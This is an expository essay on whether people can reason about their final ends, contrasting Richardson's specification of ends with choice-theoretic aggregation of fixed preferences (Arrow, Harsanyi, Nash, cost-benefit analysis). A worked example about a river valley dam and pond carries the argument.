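# Reasoning about final ends, and combining preferences taken as fixed

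## Ends, preferences and the question between the two views

Practical reasoning is thinking that aims to settle what to do. Most of it starts from something a person wants and looks for a way to get it. For example, a traveller who wants to be in Leeds by noon works out which train to catch. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can also reason about what is worth wanting, and whether people who want different things can do so together. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Henry Richardson (1994) argued that both are possible. Economists and decision theorists mostly set the matter aside, taking what each person wants as given and asking how to combine it with what everyone else wants.

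### Means and ends, preferences and utility

An end is whatever a person acts for the sake of, and a means is whatever she does or uses to reach it. At the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that the end of medicine is health, of shipbuilding a vessel, and of strategy victory. Some arts serve others, as bridle-making serves riding, so ends form chains. Some links in a chain are purely instrumental, meaning that a person pursues them only because they lead to something else and would drop them if they no longer did.

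A final end is something a person seeks for its own sake, though it may also serve a further end. Richardson (1992), writing about Aristotle, gives the example of virtue, which people seek both for itself and for the sake of eudaimonia, usually translated as happiness. Virtue counts as a final end because people would exercise it even if happiness did not result. A farmer may likewise keep an orchard both for the income and for its own sake. If he kept pruning after the income stopped, the orchard was already a final end while it was making money.

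Decision theorists seldom talk about ends and start instead from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks X above Y. Everyday talk is looser. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, observes that people ask about preferences by asking what someone would choose, what she likes better, or what she thinks would be better, and those questions can get different answers. The formal theory usually also requires the ranking to be complete, meaning that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

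Utility is a numerical record of such a ranking. Economists once used the word for a quantity of pleasure, but Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure that accurately. Since then, economists have defined utility in terms of preferences. A utility function u gives A a higher number than B exactly when the agent prefers A to B. If the ranking is all there is to record, the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 900, 2, 1 represent it equally well.

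To measure how much more someone prefers one thing to another, theorists ask about gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined. They set the best of three options at 10 and the worst at 0, then find the gamble between those two that the agent likes exactly as much as having the middle option for certain. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives her a 40% chance of the best, the middle option has utility 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. As on a temperature scale, differences are meaningful, but the zero and the size of the unit are conventions, so one person's 4 is not yet comparable with another's. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, blamed this problem for much of the trouble economists had in defining the best outcome for a society.

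A preference between two things also reveals rather little about the ends behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks, whose preference depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Two people can report the same utilities but have quite different ends, and when one person's utilities change, it can be unclear whether her ends have changed too.

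### Two old slogans

In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, an orator about whether to persuade, or a statesman about whether to produce law and order. Each assumes the end and works backwards from it, as a geometer does when analysing a construction. He asks what would bring the end about, then what would bring that about, until he reaches something he can do himself. On this account, we wish for the end and choose the means.

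Much depends on the word "means", which comes from W. D. Ross's translation. Another English version, *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance*, has "how to achieve ends" in the same place, and a little later gives "what conduces to the end" as the subject of deliberation. David Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, pointed out that such phrases cover two relations. Something can conduce to an end by causing it, as a cloak causes warmth, or by being part of it, so that having it already counts as achieving the end in whole or in part. Someone who asks what a good life would consist of is asking about parts, and the end itself becomes clearer as she answers.

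Aristotle leaves room for reasoning about final ends. In the sixth book of the Nicomachean Ethics, he describes people of practical wisdom as deliberating well about what conduces to the good life in general. Wiggins took him to hold that discovering and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem, but scholars still dispute whether Aristotle gave practical wisdom that role. Aristotle's example of the doctor fits either reading, because a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal but may need to think hard about what would count as healing a patient who is near death.

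The other slogan, David Hume's, is harder to soften. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Passions here include desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger. Part of his argument is about motivation. Through reason we discover relations among ideas, as in arithmetic, or causes and effects, but neither discovery moves us if we are indifferent to the things related. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt and go to market. The impulse comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reason directs it. Hume concluded that reason cannot oppose a passion either, since only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse and reason cannot produce one.

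Hume also argued that a passion cannot conflict with the truth, because it does not represent anything. A belief represents something and can therefore be false, but anger no more represents something than being thirsty or being more than five feet tall does. He allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on the supposed existence of something that does not exist, or when the agent picks means that will not produce the end. Even then, he thought, the fault lies in the judgement. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it when he learns that he was mistaken. Where there is no such mistake, Hume saw nothing contrary to reason in preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

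How much this rules out depends on what "reason" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) calls Hume's definition of reasoning exceedingly narrow, and notes that he had many interesting things to say about moral reasoning in the wider sense of responsible thinking about what one ought to do. It is also uncertain whether Hume was a Humean in the modern sense. Many of his followers keep one rule of practical reason, that a person should take the means necessary to her ends, which binds her whether or not she cares to follow it. The encyclopedia's *Practical Reason* says the historical Hume may well have been sceptical even of that rule.

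Eugene Garver, reviewing *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, concluded, as many readers have, that if the two slogans are right, the choice of means is rational but amoral, and our grasp of ends may be moral but cannot be rational.

### The two views

Those who take preferences as fixed start from each person's ranking of outcomes. Discussion may correct someone's beliefs about which policy leads to which outcome, and so change her choice of policy, but it doesn't change her ranking of the outcomes. The corresponding view in philosophy is instrumentalism, which Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines as the doctrine that the choice of means can be more or less rational but the ends themselves cannot. In economics, Arrow looked for a procedure that would lead from "known individual tastes" to social decisions, on the analogy of a consumer whose wants stay constant while prices and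 income vary. The people in his model need not be selfish, since they may rank whole states of society by any standard they think relevant, including equality of income. An economist can also hold preferences fixed for a calculation without believing that people cannot reason about them. Once people have the facts right, the group's remaining task is aggregation, which means using a rule to combine their rankings into one ranking or choice.

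Richardson held that people can determine their final ends rationally. They often do this by specification, adding clauses to an end to make it more definite. Sometimes they revise an end by replacing or dropping it, as in Garver's example of someone who sets out to become a doctor and finds that law school looks better the more he sees of medicine. Richardson's *Introduction* (1994) opens with the decision whether to have children. Many couples do not deliberate about it, because children simply follow marriage. Others do. A professional in a rich country who worries about pollution may stop at one child, and a poor woman elsewhere may be so disgusted by the world's injustice and cruelty that she refuses to bring a child into it. Richardson extended the account from one person's thinking to deliberation among several people, including those who disagree deeply.

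### A dam, a river and a pond

We can compare these views using one example set in an invented valley, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

The farmers in a river valley want "a secure valley". A group devoted to the river wants "a living river". The two sides can build a dam, build nothing, or dig a pond and fill it from the river in winter. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to court and stays there. Before any discussion, each side reports how much it values each outcome.

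| Outcome | Farmers | River group |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | 10 | 0 |
| No works | 0 | 10 |
| Pond filled in winter | 4 | 4 |
| Deadlock in court | 0 | 0 |

Each group counts as a single agent here, and the reports are honest, so neither group chose its 4 as a bargaining tactic. The farmers' 4 means that they like the pond exactly as much as a gamble with a 40% chance of the dam and a 60% chance of nothing being built. The river group likes the pond as much as a gamble with a 40% chance of nothing being built and a 60% chance of the dam. For any sums, I also assume that the two scales are comparable, so that a point for the farmers counts the same as a point for the river group, although the method of gambles does not justify this assumption.

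Then the two sides talk. They learn no new facts, because everyone already knew how much water the pond would hold, what it would cost and how it would affect the river in each season. Nobody makes threats or offers money. By the end, both sides value the pond at 8, and their other values are unchanged. Farmers who would once have given up the pond for a 45% chance of the dam would now want a chance above 80%.

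One common way to handle conflicting preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to modify at least one of them, as happens when people in a negotiation or discussion move closer to each other's views. This describes the change in the valley but does not explain it.

An account of the change has to explain whether reasoning caused it, because people also change their views in long meetings when they get tired or take a liking to someone across the table. If reasoning brought the farmers from 4 to 8, there should be considerations that led them there and that support the higher figure. People may feel sure that reason was at work, but Hume held that some passions, benevolence among them, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Showing that people talk about their ends is not enough either. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, granted that an opponent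 could accept this and call it "a purely verbal victory", because deliberation that modifies ends might still not be rational.

It is also unclear whether the farmers' ends changed at all. A person who stops believing that fluoride prevents tooth decay may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste while caring about her teeth as much as before. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that a wide range of apparent changes in taste, including addiction and fashion, could be explained by stable preferences together with changes in information, prices and income. The farmers' example rules out new facts, but that may not settle the matter, since someone can know every fact about a pond without having drawn a conclusion from two of them together. It is also possible that "a secure valley" was too vague an end to determine the value of a pond, and that the farmers made it more definite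 without giving it up.

The last question is who is capable of this. Some philosophers take preferences to be states of mind, which humans and perhaps the higher animals have, while machines and institutions only behave as if they had them. Others attribute preferences to anything with states that play the right part in producing its behaviour. In decision theory and in writing about artificial agents, the counterpart of a final end is a terminal value, which is what an agent's choices are ultimately meant to secure. If one of the parties in the valley were an agent with fixed terminal values, it could learn what the pond does and accept the pond as better than a deadlock. Whether it could come to value the pond at 8 in the way the farmers did depends on what the farmers were doing when they came to value it.

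## How choice theory combines preferences it takes as given

People often switch their support from one policy to another without changing which outcomes they want. Suppose that, before the talks, the farmers in the valley can either campaign for the dam or sign up for the pond. They value the dam at 10, the pond at 4 and deadlock at 0. They think a campaign has a 60% chance of winning the dam and a 40% chance of ending in deadlock, so campaigning is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 to them, and they campaign. Then their lawyer tells them that the chance of winning is closer to 30%. Campaigning is now worth about 3, so they sign up for the pond, even though they value each outcome the same as before.

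The farmers changed a preference over acts, which depends on what they believe each act will lead to. They kept their basic preferences, which rank outcomes. The economist Amartya Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, similarly distinguished basic from non-basic value judgements. A judgement is basic if it rests on no factual assumption beyond what the judgement is about. Someone who makes a non-basic judgement relies on further assumptions, often without noticing, and may withdraw the judgement after learning more, or even after seeing what follows from applying it.

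It can be hard to tell which kind of preference someone has. Richardson (2003), in *Democratic Rule Must Be Reasoned*, mentions endangered species, which many people came to care about only because of publicity. They may have acquired a new basic preference, or they may have cared about wildlife all along and learned where it was in danger. Choice theorists usually avoid the problem by describing outcomes very fully. "Dam" then stands for everything that would follow from building the dam, so the farmers have nothing more to learn about it.

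### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked which rules could turn several people's rankings into one ranking for the group. Such a rule uses only each person's ranking of the same options, with ties allowed, and not how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow thought information about strength would be useless even if someone could collect it, because nobody could compare one person's strength of preference with another's.

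Arrow laid down conditions for an acceptable rule. He restated them in 1963, and theorists now usually give them in this form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
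- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group must always share, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all five conditions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* restates this result as the claim that the conditions other than non-dictatorship, which look innocuous, together require a dictator. Majority voting on each pair of options fails the social ordering condition, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

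The independence condition excludes methods such as the Borda count. Leaving deadlock aside, suppose each side in the valley gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third. The farmers rank the dam first, the pond second and no works third, and the river group has the opposite ranking, so each option gets 2 points in total. Now suppose the farmers move the pond below no works. The dam still has 2 points, but the pond has only 1. The group now ranks the dam above the pond, although neither side has changed its preference between the two.

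The political scientist William Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. Other theorists reply that a good rule need not meet every condition. Arrow called the conditions value judgements and accepted that they are not always desirable. A group can also avoid the result if its members' rankings are similar enough, for example if they are single-peaked along a left-right line.

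For the valley, it matters more that the framework uses only rankings. Both sides rank the pond second before the talks, when it is worth 4 to each, and still rank it second afterwards, when it is worth 8. A rule that uses only their rankings of the four outcomes must therefore give the same result both times. Weak Pareto settles only that the pond is better than deadlock, since both sides strictly prefer it.

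Arrow did allow for changes of taste in one sense. He wanted a rule that people could adopt before anyone knew their preferences, so it had to work for whatever rankings they turned out to have. An early critic, Ian Little, agreed that new tastes might call for a new social ordering, but saw no reason why it should resemble the old one in any particular way. Neither asked how a person comes to change her ranking or whether she has good reason to. Lorenz and Neumann (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics and Collective Decisions*, observe that social choice theory usually leaves out how people form their preferences before a procedure combines them.

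### Harsanyi's weighted sum

To distinguish a pond worth 4 from a pond worth 8, a theorist needs utilities based on gambles. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, worked out how a society must combine these utilities if it is to be as consistent about risk as its members. He assumed that each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which require preferences to be complete and transitive and to meet conditions on gambles. For example, someone who likes two prizes equally must not mind which of them a gamble offers. He also assumed that society has preferences that obey the same axioms, and that society is indifferent between two prospects if every individual is.

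From these assumptions it follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The valley example shows why. Set society's utility for deadlock at 0, and call its utility for the dam 10a and for no works 10b. A lottery with a 40% chance of the dam, a 40% chance of no works and a 20% chance of deadlock is worth 4 to the farmers and 4 to the river group, the same as the pond. Both groups are indifferent between the lottery and the pond, so society must be as well. By expected utility theory, society values the lottery at 0.4 × 10a + 0.4 × 10b, so it must value the pond at 4a + 4b. This is the weighted sum of the farmers' and the river group's utilities for the pond, with weights a and b.

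So far a weight could be zero or even negative. To make all the weights positive, theorists add the condition that society must prefer one prospect to another whenever somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference. The weights can still be unequal. The online essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares the result to an election in which some people's votes count for more. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. He asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in the place of anyone in society, and answered that a rational person would choose by the average of everyone's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with the first compelling arguments for adding utilities, a step that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had taken for granted.

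If a point for the farmers counts the same as a point for the river group, the dam and no works each score 10 in the valley and the pond scores 8, so the pond loses. It also loses under any other positive weights a and b, because its score, 4a + 4b, is at most eight times the larger weight, while the better of the dam and no works scores ten times the larger weight. The weights decide only whether the dam or no works wins. After the talks, the pond scores 8a + 8b, and it wins unless one side's weight is at least four times the other's.

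A sum takes no account of how the total is shared. With equal weights, tossing a fair coin to choose between the dam and no works scores 10, the same as building the dam. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society may reasonably prefer the coin, because it gives both sides a chance. On Harsanyi's assumptions society can't prefer it, since a gamble between two equally good outcomes is as good as either. Numbers drawn from people's attitudes to risk also may not measure how well off those people are. If they don't, Harsanyi's total is not a total of welfare, though the theorem still holds.

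### Nash's bargaining solution

Harsanyi's formula ranks outcomes from the standpoint of society. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked instead what two people should expect to agree on when each wants the best deal for themselves. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. They can agree on any available outcome or on a lottery between outcomes. If they do not agree, they get the disagreement outcome, which has a utility of 0 for each of them.

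Nash required four things of a solution:

- There must be no available agreement that both would prefer.
- If the two are in symmetrical positions, they must gain equally.
- If some options drop out but the agreed one remains, the agreement must stay the same.
- Changing the units in which one person's utility is measured must make no difference.

The only solution that meets these conditions is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains. If disagreement is worth d₁ and d₂ rather than 0, it maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where neither factor may be negative. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, later showed that the first condition can be replaced by the weaker requirement that both sides gain.

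To prove this, we first rescale the utilities, whose units are arbitrary, so that the agreement with the largest product gives each person 1. No available agreement gives them more than 2 in total, because otherwise some lottery between it and the point (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So all the agreements fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose totals never exceed 2. In that set, the first two conditions make (1, 1) the solution. By the third condition, it remains the solution when we remove the options we added.

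Nash's own example shows how maximizing the product of two people's gains differs from maximizing their sum. Bill and Jack have no money, but they can barter. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher sum but a product of only 56. Doubling all of Jack's numbers changes only the units. The products become 120 and 112, so giving up the ball still yields the higher product. But both sums become 22, so keeping the ball no longer yields a higher sum. Because changing one person's units doesn't affect which trade has the highest product, Nash didn't need to compare one person's utility with another's.

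In the valley, with deadlock worth 0 to both sides, the possibilities look like this:

| Option | Farmers | River group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| No works | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Pond, before the talks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Fair coin between dam and no works | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Pond, after the talks | 8 | 8 | 16 | 64 |

Before the talks, both sides would rather toss the coin than have the pond, since 5 is more than 4. The fair coin is also Nash's solution, because a biased coin gives a smaller product of the two sides' gains. A 40% chance of the dam and a 60% chance of no works, for example, gives 4 × 6 = 24, while the fair coin gives 5 × 5 = 25. Nash said that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

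In a real valley, the two sides might not trust a coin toss, because the loser gets an outcome worth 0, no better than deadlock, and so has nothing to lose by going to court. Nash's model excludes this possibility by assuming that both sides carry out whatever they agree. With the pond, each side has 4 to lose by breaking the agreement. Farmers and river campaigners who choose the pond over the coin toss may therefore still have the same ends they started with.

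The solution also depends heavily on what happens if there is no agreement. Suppose a court case would cost both sides money but leave the river alone for some years, so that deadlock is still worth 0 to the farmers but is worth 4 to the river group. The highest product now comes from a lottery with a 30% chance of the dam and a 70% chance of no works, which is worth 3 to the farmers and 7 to the river group. The river group does better because it has less to fear from deadlock. If deadlock leaves the river as it is, at no cost, it is worth 10 to the river group. There is then no bargain, because no agreement can improve on that for the group, and Nash restricted his theory to cases in which both sides might gain. Even after the talks, the river group would be giving up an outcome worth 10 for a pond worth 8.

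### Reasons for taking preferences as given

Economists who take preferences as given often do so out of respect for people's judgement. Arrow said his conditions "express the doctrines of citizens' sovereignty and rationality". If the farmers say the pond is worth 4 to them, an official who enters 8 because they would say 8 after thinking harder is no longer counting their opinion. In *Preferences in their Place* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman separates this argument about democratic legitimacy from the claim that values are nothing more than what people prefer. He calls considerations of the second kind something of a red herring. Someone can believe that a living river is valuable whether or not anybody wants one, and still think a government should act on what its citizens want.

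Respecting people's judgement differs from being concerned for their welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that preferences are not always self-interested and that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. A member of the river group may want the river to flourish after her death. If it does, her preference is satisfied, but she is not obviously better off.

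Even someone who thinks preferences need correcting may distrust whoever would correct them. Officials and the people who run public meetings have interests of their own. If the company that would dig the pond also hired the facilitator, a rise from 4 to 8 would be unsurprising and would not count in the pond's favour. Counting the original reports limits an organiser's influence but does not remove it, because the organiser may also decide which options people rank.

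Fixed preferences also make for clear predictions. We can use the farmers' numbers to predict which gambles they would take in place of the pond, and then test the prediction. If theorists may suppose that tastes have changed whenever a prediction fails, they can explain any result afterwards, which is one reason Stigler and Becker looked for changes in prices and information instead. This is a good rule for research, but it doesn't show that tastes never change. The arguments from respect and distrust also don't show that people cannot reason about their ends. At most, they show that others should be slow to do it for them, and nobody overrules a farmer who revises her own valuation after talking to her neighbours.

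### Richardson's objections

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis. An analyst puts a value on each effect of a project, usually the amount people would pay to obtain or avoid it, and subtracts the costs from the benefits. In *The Stupidity of the Cost-Benefit Standard*, Richardson (2000) granted that the analysis can supply useful information but objected to treating its result as the standard for public choices. He argued that intelligent deliberation requires people to be willing and able to revise their aims as new information comes in, and that the cost-benefit standard does not allow for this. In the valley, an analyst who had recorded the pond at 4 would reject it and have no reason to ask whether the farmers might come to see it differently.

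Klosko (2005), in *Democracy and Liberty*, reviews Richardson's book *Democratic Autonomy* and reports three more specific objections to basing policy on combined preferences. The first is that people often haven't thought their preferences through. Sen describes a survey in which people said they would pay, on average, about as much to save 2,000 migratory birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Perhaps they had never considered how much a bird was worth to them, and named a sum that seemed decent for a good cause. Sen was wary of calling such answers irrational without knowing what the respondents were trying to achieve.

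A choice theorist can reply that the analyst should give people the facts and time to think, and then add up their preferences. Sen went further and proposed treating the weights on different benefits as tentative, working out which projects come out best, and then letting people reconsider the weights after seeing the results. He thought that the format of cost-benefit analysis allows this, although mainstream practice goes only from weights to results. His proposal answers Richardson's complaint about the general method, but it incorporates much of what Richardson wanted, because an analyst who lets people revise their weights in this way is no longer simply collecting preferences.

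It also leaves open which preferences to count when a project changes people's values, as can happen when it moves them from the country to the city. Sen asked whether the analyst should then use the old values or the new ones, and admitted that he had no great solution. The same difficulty arises in the valley, where the pond loses at 4 and wins at 8, and no rule for combining the numbers can determine which of them to use.

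Richardson next objects that nobody knows everyone's preferences. Asking people does not always help, because the question may be strange. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, an economist might ask a person what she would pay to undo all the losses. If she says $20, the standard interpretation is that she would pay $20 if that alone would undo them all. Sen says no practical person could take that possibility seriously. Her contribution may depend on what others contribute, which the question leaves out. Sen proposed describing the actual alternatives, including what everyone else would do, and asking people to choose between them.

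Some rules need little information. In *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017) analysed a procedure in which two people drawn at random bargain over what to do, then another two bargain with the first pair's result as the fallback if they disagree, and so on. Nobody has to list the options or report a full ranking. On a campus where students want a gym, a library or a student centre, a pair might come up with new gym equipment, better dining and some scholarships. The model represents options as points in a network, such as a line or a grid, and measures how far the outcome is from each person's favourite. After at most nine rounds, the expected total distance is less than 1.22 times the smallest possible, however large the population. By contrast, a method that can only choose some participant's favourite option cannot guarantee better than twice the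 smallest total. The people in this model compromise and discover new options while their preferences stay the same, so a group that reaches a new plan through discussion may not have revised any preferences.

The third objection is that combining preferences assumes commensurability, meaning that a single scale can represent everything that matters in a choice before anyone makes it. This objection has force against cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on both living rivers and dry kitchens before anyone decides, but it has less force against choice theory in general. Rules like those Arrow studied use only rankings, so they need no scale common to different people. Nash's solution needs none either, because the same agreement has the largest product whatever units each person's utility is measured in. Nor does a person need a scale in her own head to rank her options. She can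 weigh them however she likes, and the utility function only records the resulting ranking. Sidgwick and others have argued that rational choice does need a single scale, but the formal theory does not depend on that claim.

Most of these rules need a complete ranking from each person, which is hard to give for someone who has not decided how a dam compares with a pond. Sen argued that a complete ranking is not essential, because a sensible chooser only has to avoid picking something worse than another available option. In the old story, Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better, but either would have been better than starving. An analyst can likewise use a range of weights instead of exact ones and see which conclusions hold across the range. In the valley before the talks, the pond loses on every positive pair of weights, so the analyst can reject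 it without deciding how the farmers' interests compare with the river's.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis have also questioned whether its critics have anything better to offer. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the judge Richard Posner (2000) responded to papers from the conference where Richardson and Sen had presented theirs. He maintained that the method is useful whether or not anyone solves the philosophical problems. Matthew Adler and Eric Posner (2009) replied to a later group of critics in *New foundations of cost–benefit analysis*, arguing that some of the demands on the method were ones that no reasonable decision procedure could meet.

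Richardson accepted that calling the cost-benefit standard stupid would be unfair if a democracy had no more intelligent way to decide, and he sketched one based on public deliberation. Klosko doubted that it was realistic. American agencies produce tens of thousands of pages of rules every year, many legislators do not read the bills they vote on, and citizens who took part would have to give up a lot of time and be willing to change the ends of their own lives as well as their views on policy. Richardson's answer to part of this was that leaving ends out of the discussion doesn't leave them to the voters. A legislature cannot state goals that are both definite enough to guide an agency and flexible enough to fit every case, so officials settle some of the ends themselves. If a law told the valley's water board only to provide "a secure valley", the board would have to decide what counted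 as secure.

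## What it is to specify an end

The water board's trouble with "a secure valley" is common outside government too. People often have an end before they know what would count as achieving it. A man who resolves to be a good father can't begin by looking for means, because he hasn't decided what they should bring about.

Aurel Kolnai's 1962 paper "Deliberation Is of Ends" reverses Aristotle's slogan in its title. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to Kolnai and Bernard Williams the strong view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. A defender of this view can say that the traveller looking up trains to Leeds is only finding out a fact about trains, and that she has a practical question once taking the early train would mean missing breakfast with her daughter. Many philosophers who accept reasoning about ends still treat the search for means as a central case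 of practical reasoning. The idea of specification is compatible with either position.

Wiggins found support for a more modest view in Aristotle's remark that choice distinguishes people's characters better than action does. If people only chose means to an end they all shared, their choices would mostly show how clever they were. Wiggins argued that the self-indulgent man's choices show his character because they reveal his misconception of the end. He and his temperate neighbour both want to live well, but he thinks living well consists largely of eating. On this reading, choosing partly involves settling on one version of the end.

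*Specificationism* (Millgram, 2008) illustrates the same point with an engineering project. During the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, invested about half a billion francs in an automated transport system called Aramis. A traveller would key in a destination and ride there without changing cars or stopping on the way. A commuter stuck in traffic might say that somebody should build it, but Millgram's answer is "build what?" Nobody could ask suppliers to bid for a part until the designers had finished deciding what they wanted built.

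The designers settled on small cars that would run close together, without couplings, through the busy parts of the network and separate as they neared their destinations. Engineers never got this to work properly, and the project ended in 1987. The failure doesn't show that the original goal was too general, since engineers can also fail to reach a definite goal. Aramis differs from the cases that interested Richardson, because hardly anyone wants a metro for its own sake, but final ends can be just as general. "A living river" gives someone planning a pond about as little guidance as "no changes and no stops" gave a supplier of motors.

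### Richardson's definition

Richardson first defined specification in a 1990 paper about norms, and applied the idea to ends in his 1994 book. A norm requires, forbids or permits something, as "keep your promises" does. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan 2024) lists three conditions that a new norm must meet to specify an old one. *Pandemics and the precautionary principle* (Nordgren 2023) also requires both norms to be of the same type, so a permission, for example, cannot specify a requirement.

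The first condition on Furlan's list is that whatever satisfies the new norm's absolute counterpart must also satisfy the old norm's absolute counterpart. To get the absolute counterpart of a norm, we replace "generally" with "always". Nordgren explains that an ordinary norm holds "for most actions x" and its counterpart "for all actions x". "Generally, keep your promises" becomes "keep every promise". Nobody has to believe the strict version, which serves only for comparison. It is hard to say exactly which ways of behaving satisfy a norm that holds only generally, but a strict norm separates those that satisfy it from those that don't. If S(p\*) is the set of possibilities that satisfy the new norm's absolute counterpart and S(q\*) the set that satisfy the old one's, the condition is

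S(p\*) ⊆ S(q\*)

This says that the first set lies wholly inside the second.

Richardson thought that the norms and ends we begin with are not absolute. Philosophers who hope to reconstruct practical reasoning as deduction need a premise that covers every act of some kind, such as every promise. Richardson considered that hope a distraction, and without it there is less reason to read "keep your promises" as covering every promise. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross held that duties allow exceptions when they conflict. Furlan notes that if a promise to meet a friend and a duty to help an accident victim were both absolute, a conflict between them could not be resolved.

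We can ask what states of affairs would achieve an end. Suppose the river group's members make "a living river" more definite by saying they want "a river to which the salmon return each year". Salmon might also return each year up a concrete channel to a hatchery, and few people would call that channel a living river, so the group could achieve the more definite end without achieving the original one.

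The same problem affects a well-known example in medical ethics. The textbook writers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress offered "Follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. An advance directive is a document in which a patient says how doctors should treat her if she can no longer decide. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) points out that a patient may change her mind without updating the document. Doctors who follow it then satisfy the new norm but fail to respect her autonomy. The paper's remedy is to keep the original words and add to them, so that the norm is to respect autonomy by following the directive. The river group can likewise say "a living river, to which the salmon return each year". Any river that fits this description is a living river, and the shorter phrase does no harm as long as everyone understands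 it to include the original end.

The new version must also add something substantive. Richardson permits clauses that say what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom someone is to act, or how she is to pursue or conceive an end. The salmon clause says what must happen in the river and when. Changing "every" to "some" isn't enough, and neither is a bare exception, such as "a living river, except where it isn't one". The line between a substantive addition and a bare exception is not always clear. Beauchamp proposed that doctors must respect a parent's refusal of treatment for a child unless the refusal amounts to abuse or neglect, or violates the child's rights. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* suggests that this seems to break Richardson's ban on merely adding exceptions, but the added words also say a good deal about which refusals deserve respect.

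The last condition is that the clauses must be relevant to the original end. "A living river, beside which a band plays on Sundays" meets all the other conditions, since any river that fits the description is a living one and the clause says what happens, where and when. But the band has nothing to do with whether the river is alive, so the group has only added a second wish to its first. The definition gives no test for relevance, so people have to judge whether a clause is relevant.

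The definition also doesn't say how far specification should go. The salmon clause leaves open how many fish must return and whether one bad year matters. Furlan cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that rules always leave room for interpretation, and suspects that enthusiasm for specification comes from a wish to remove that room. Richardson claimed only that once people have specified their norms well enough for a given context, it will be sufficiently obvious what they should do. Suppose the dam would block the salmon but the pond, which is filled only in winter, would not. The river group then knows enough to distinguish between the two. If someone later proposes a fish farm at the river mouth, the group may have to think again.

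### Finding means, applying rules and weighing

The ban on netting at the river mouth that the river group's members might campaign for is a means. It could stop all the netting there and still bring back no fish, and then the members would have gained nothing they wanted. If the salmon return, the members have part of what they wanted. Wiggins drew this distinction between a cause of an end and a constituent of it. It also applies to Aramis, where travelling without a change was part of the goal and the choice of motor was a means to it.

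People can easily mistake a new end for a specification of an old one. Garver describes someone who at first wants national security and comes to choose courageous deeds for their own sake. Garver says this person revises the end by specifying it and limiting it to what one person can achieve. By Richardson's definition that isn't quite right, because a soldier may fight courageously while the country falls. "National security, defended by courageous deeds" would count as a specification, but a soldier who would value courage even in defeat has acquired another final end.

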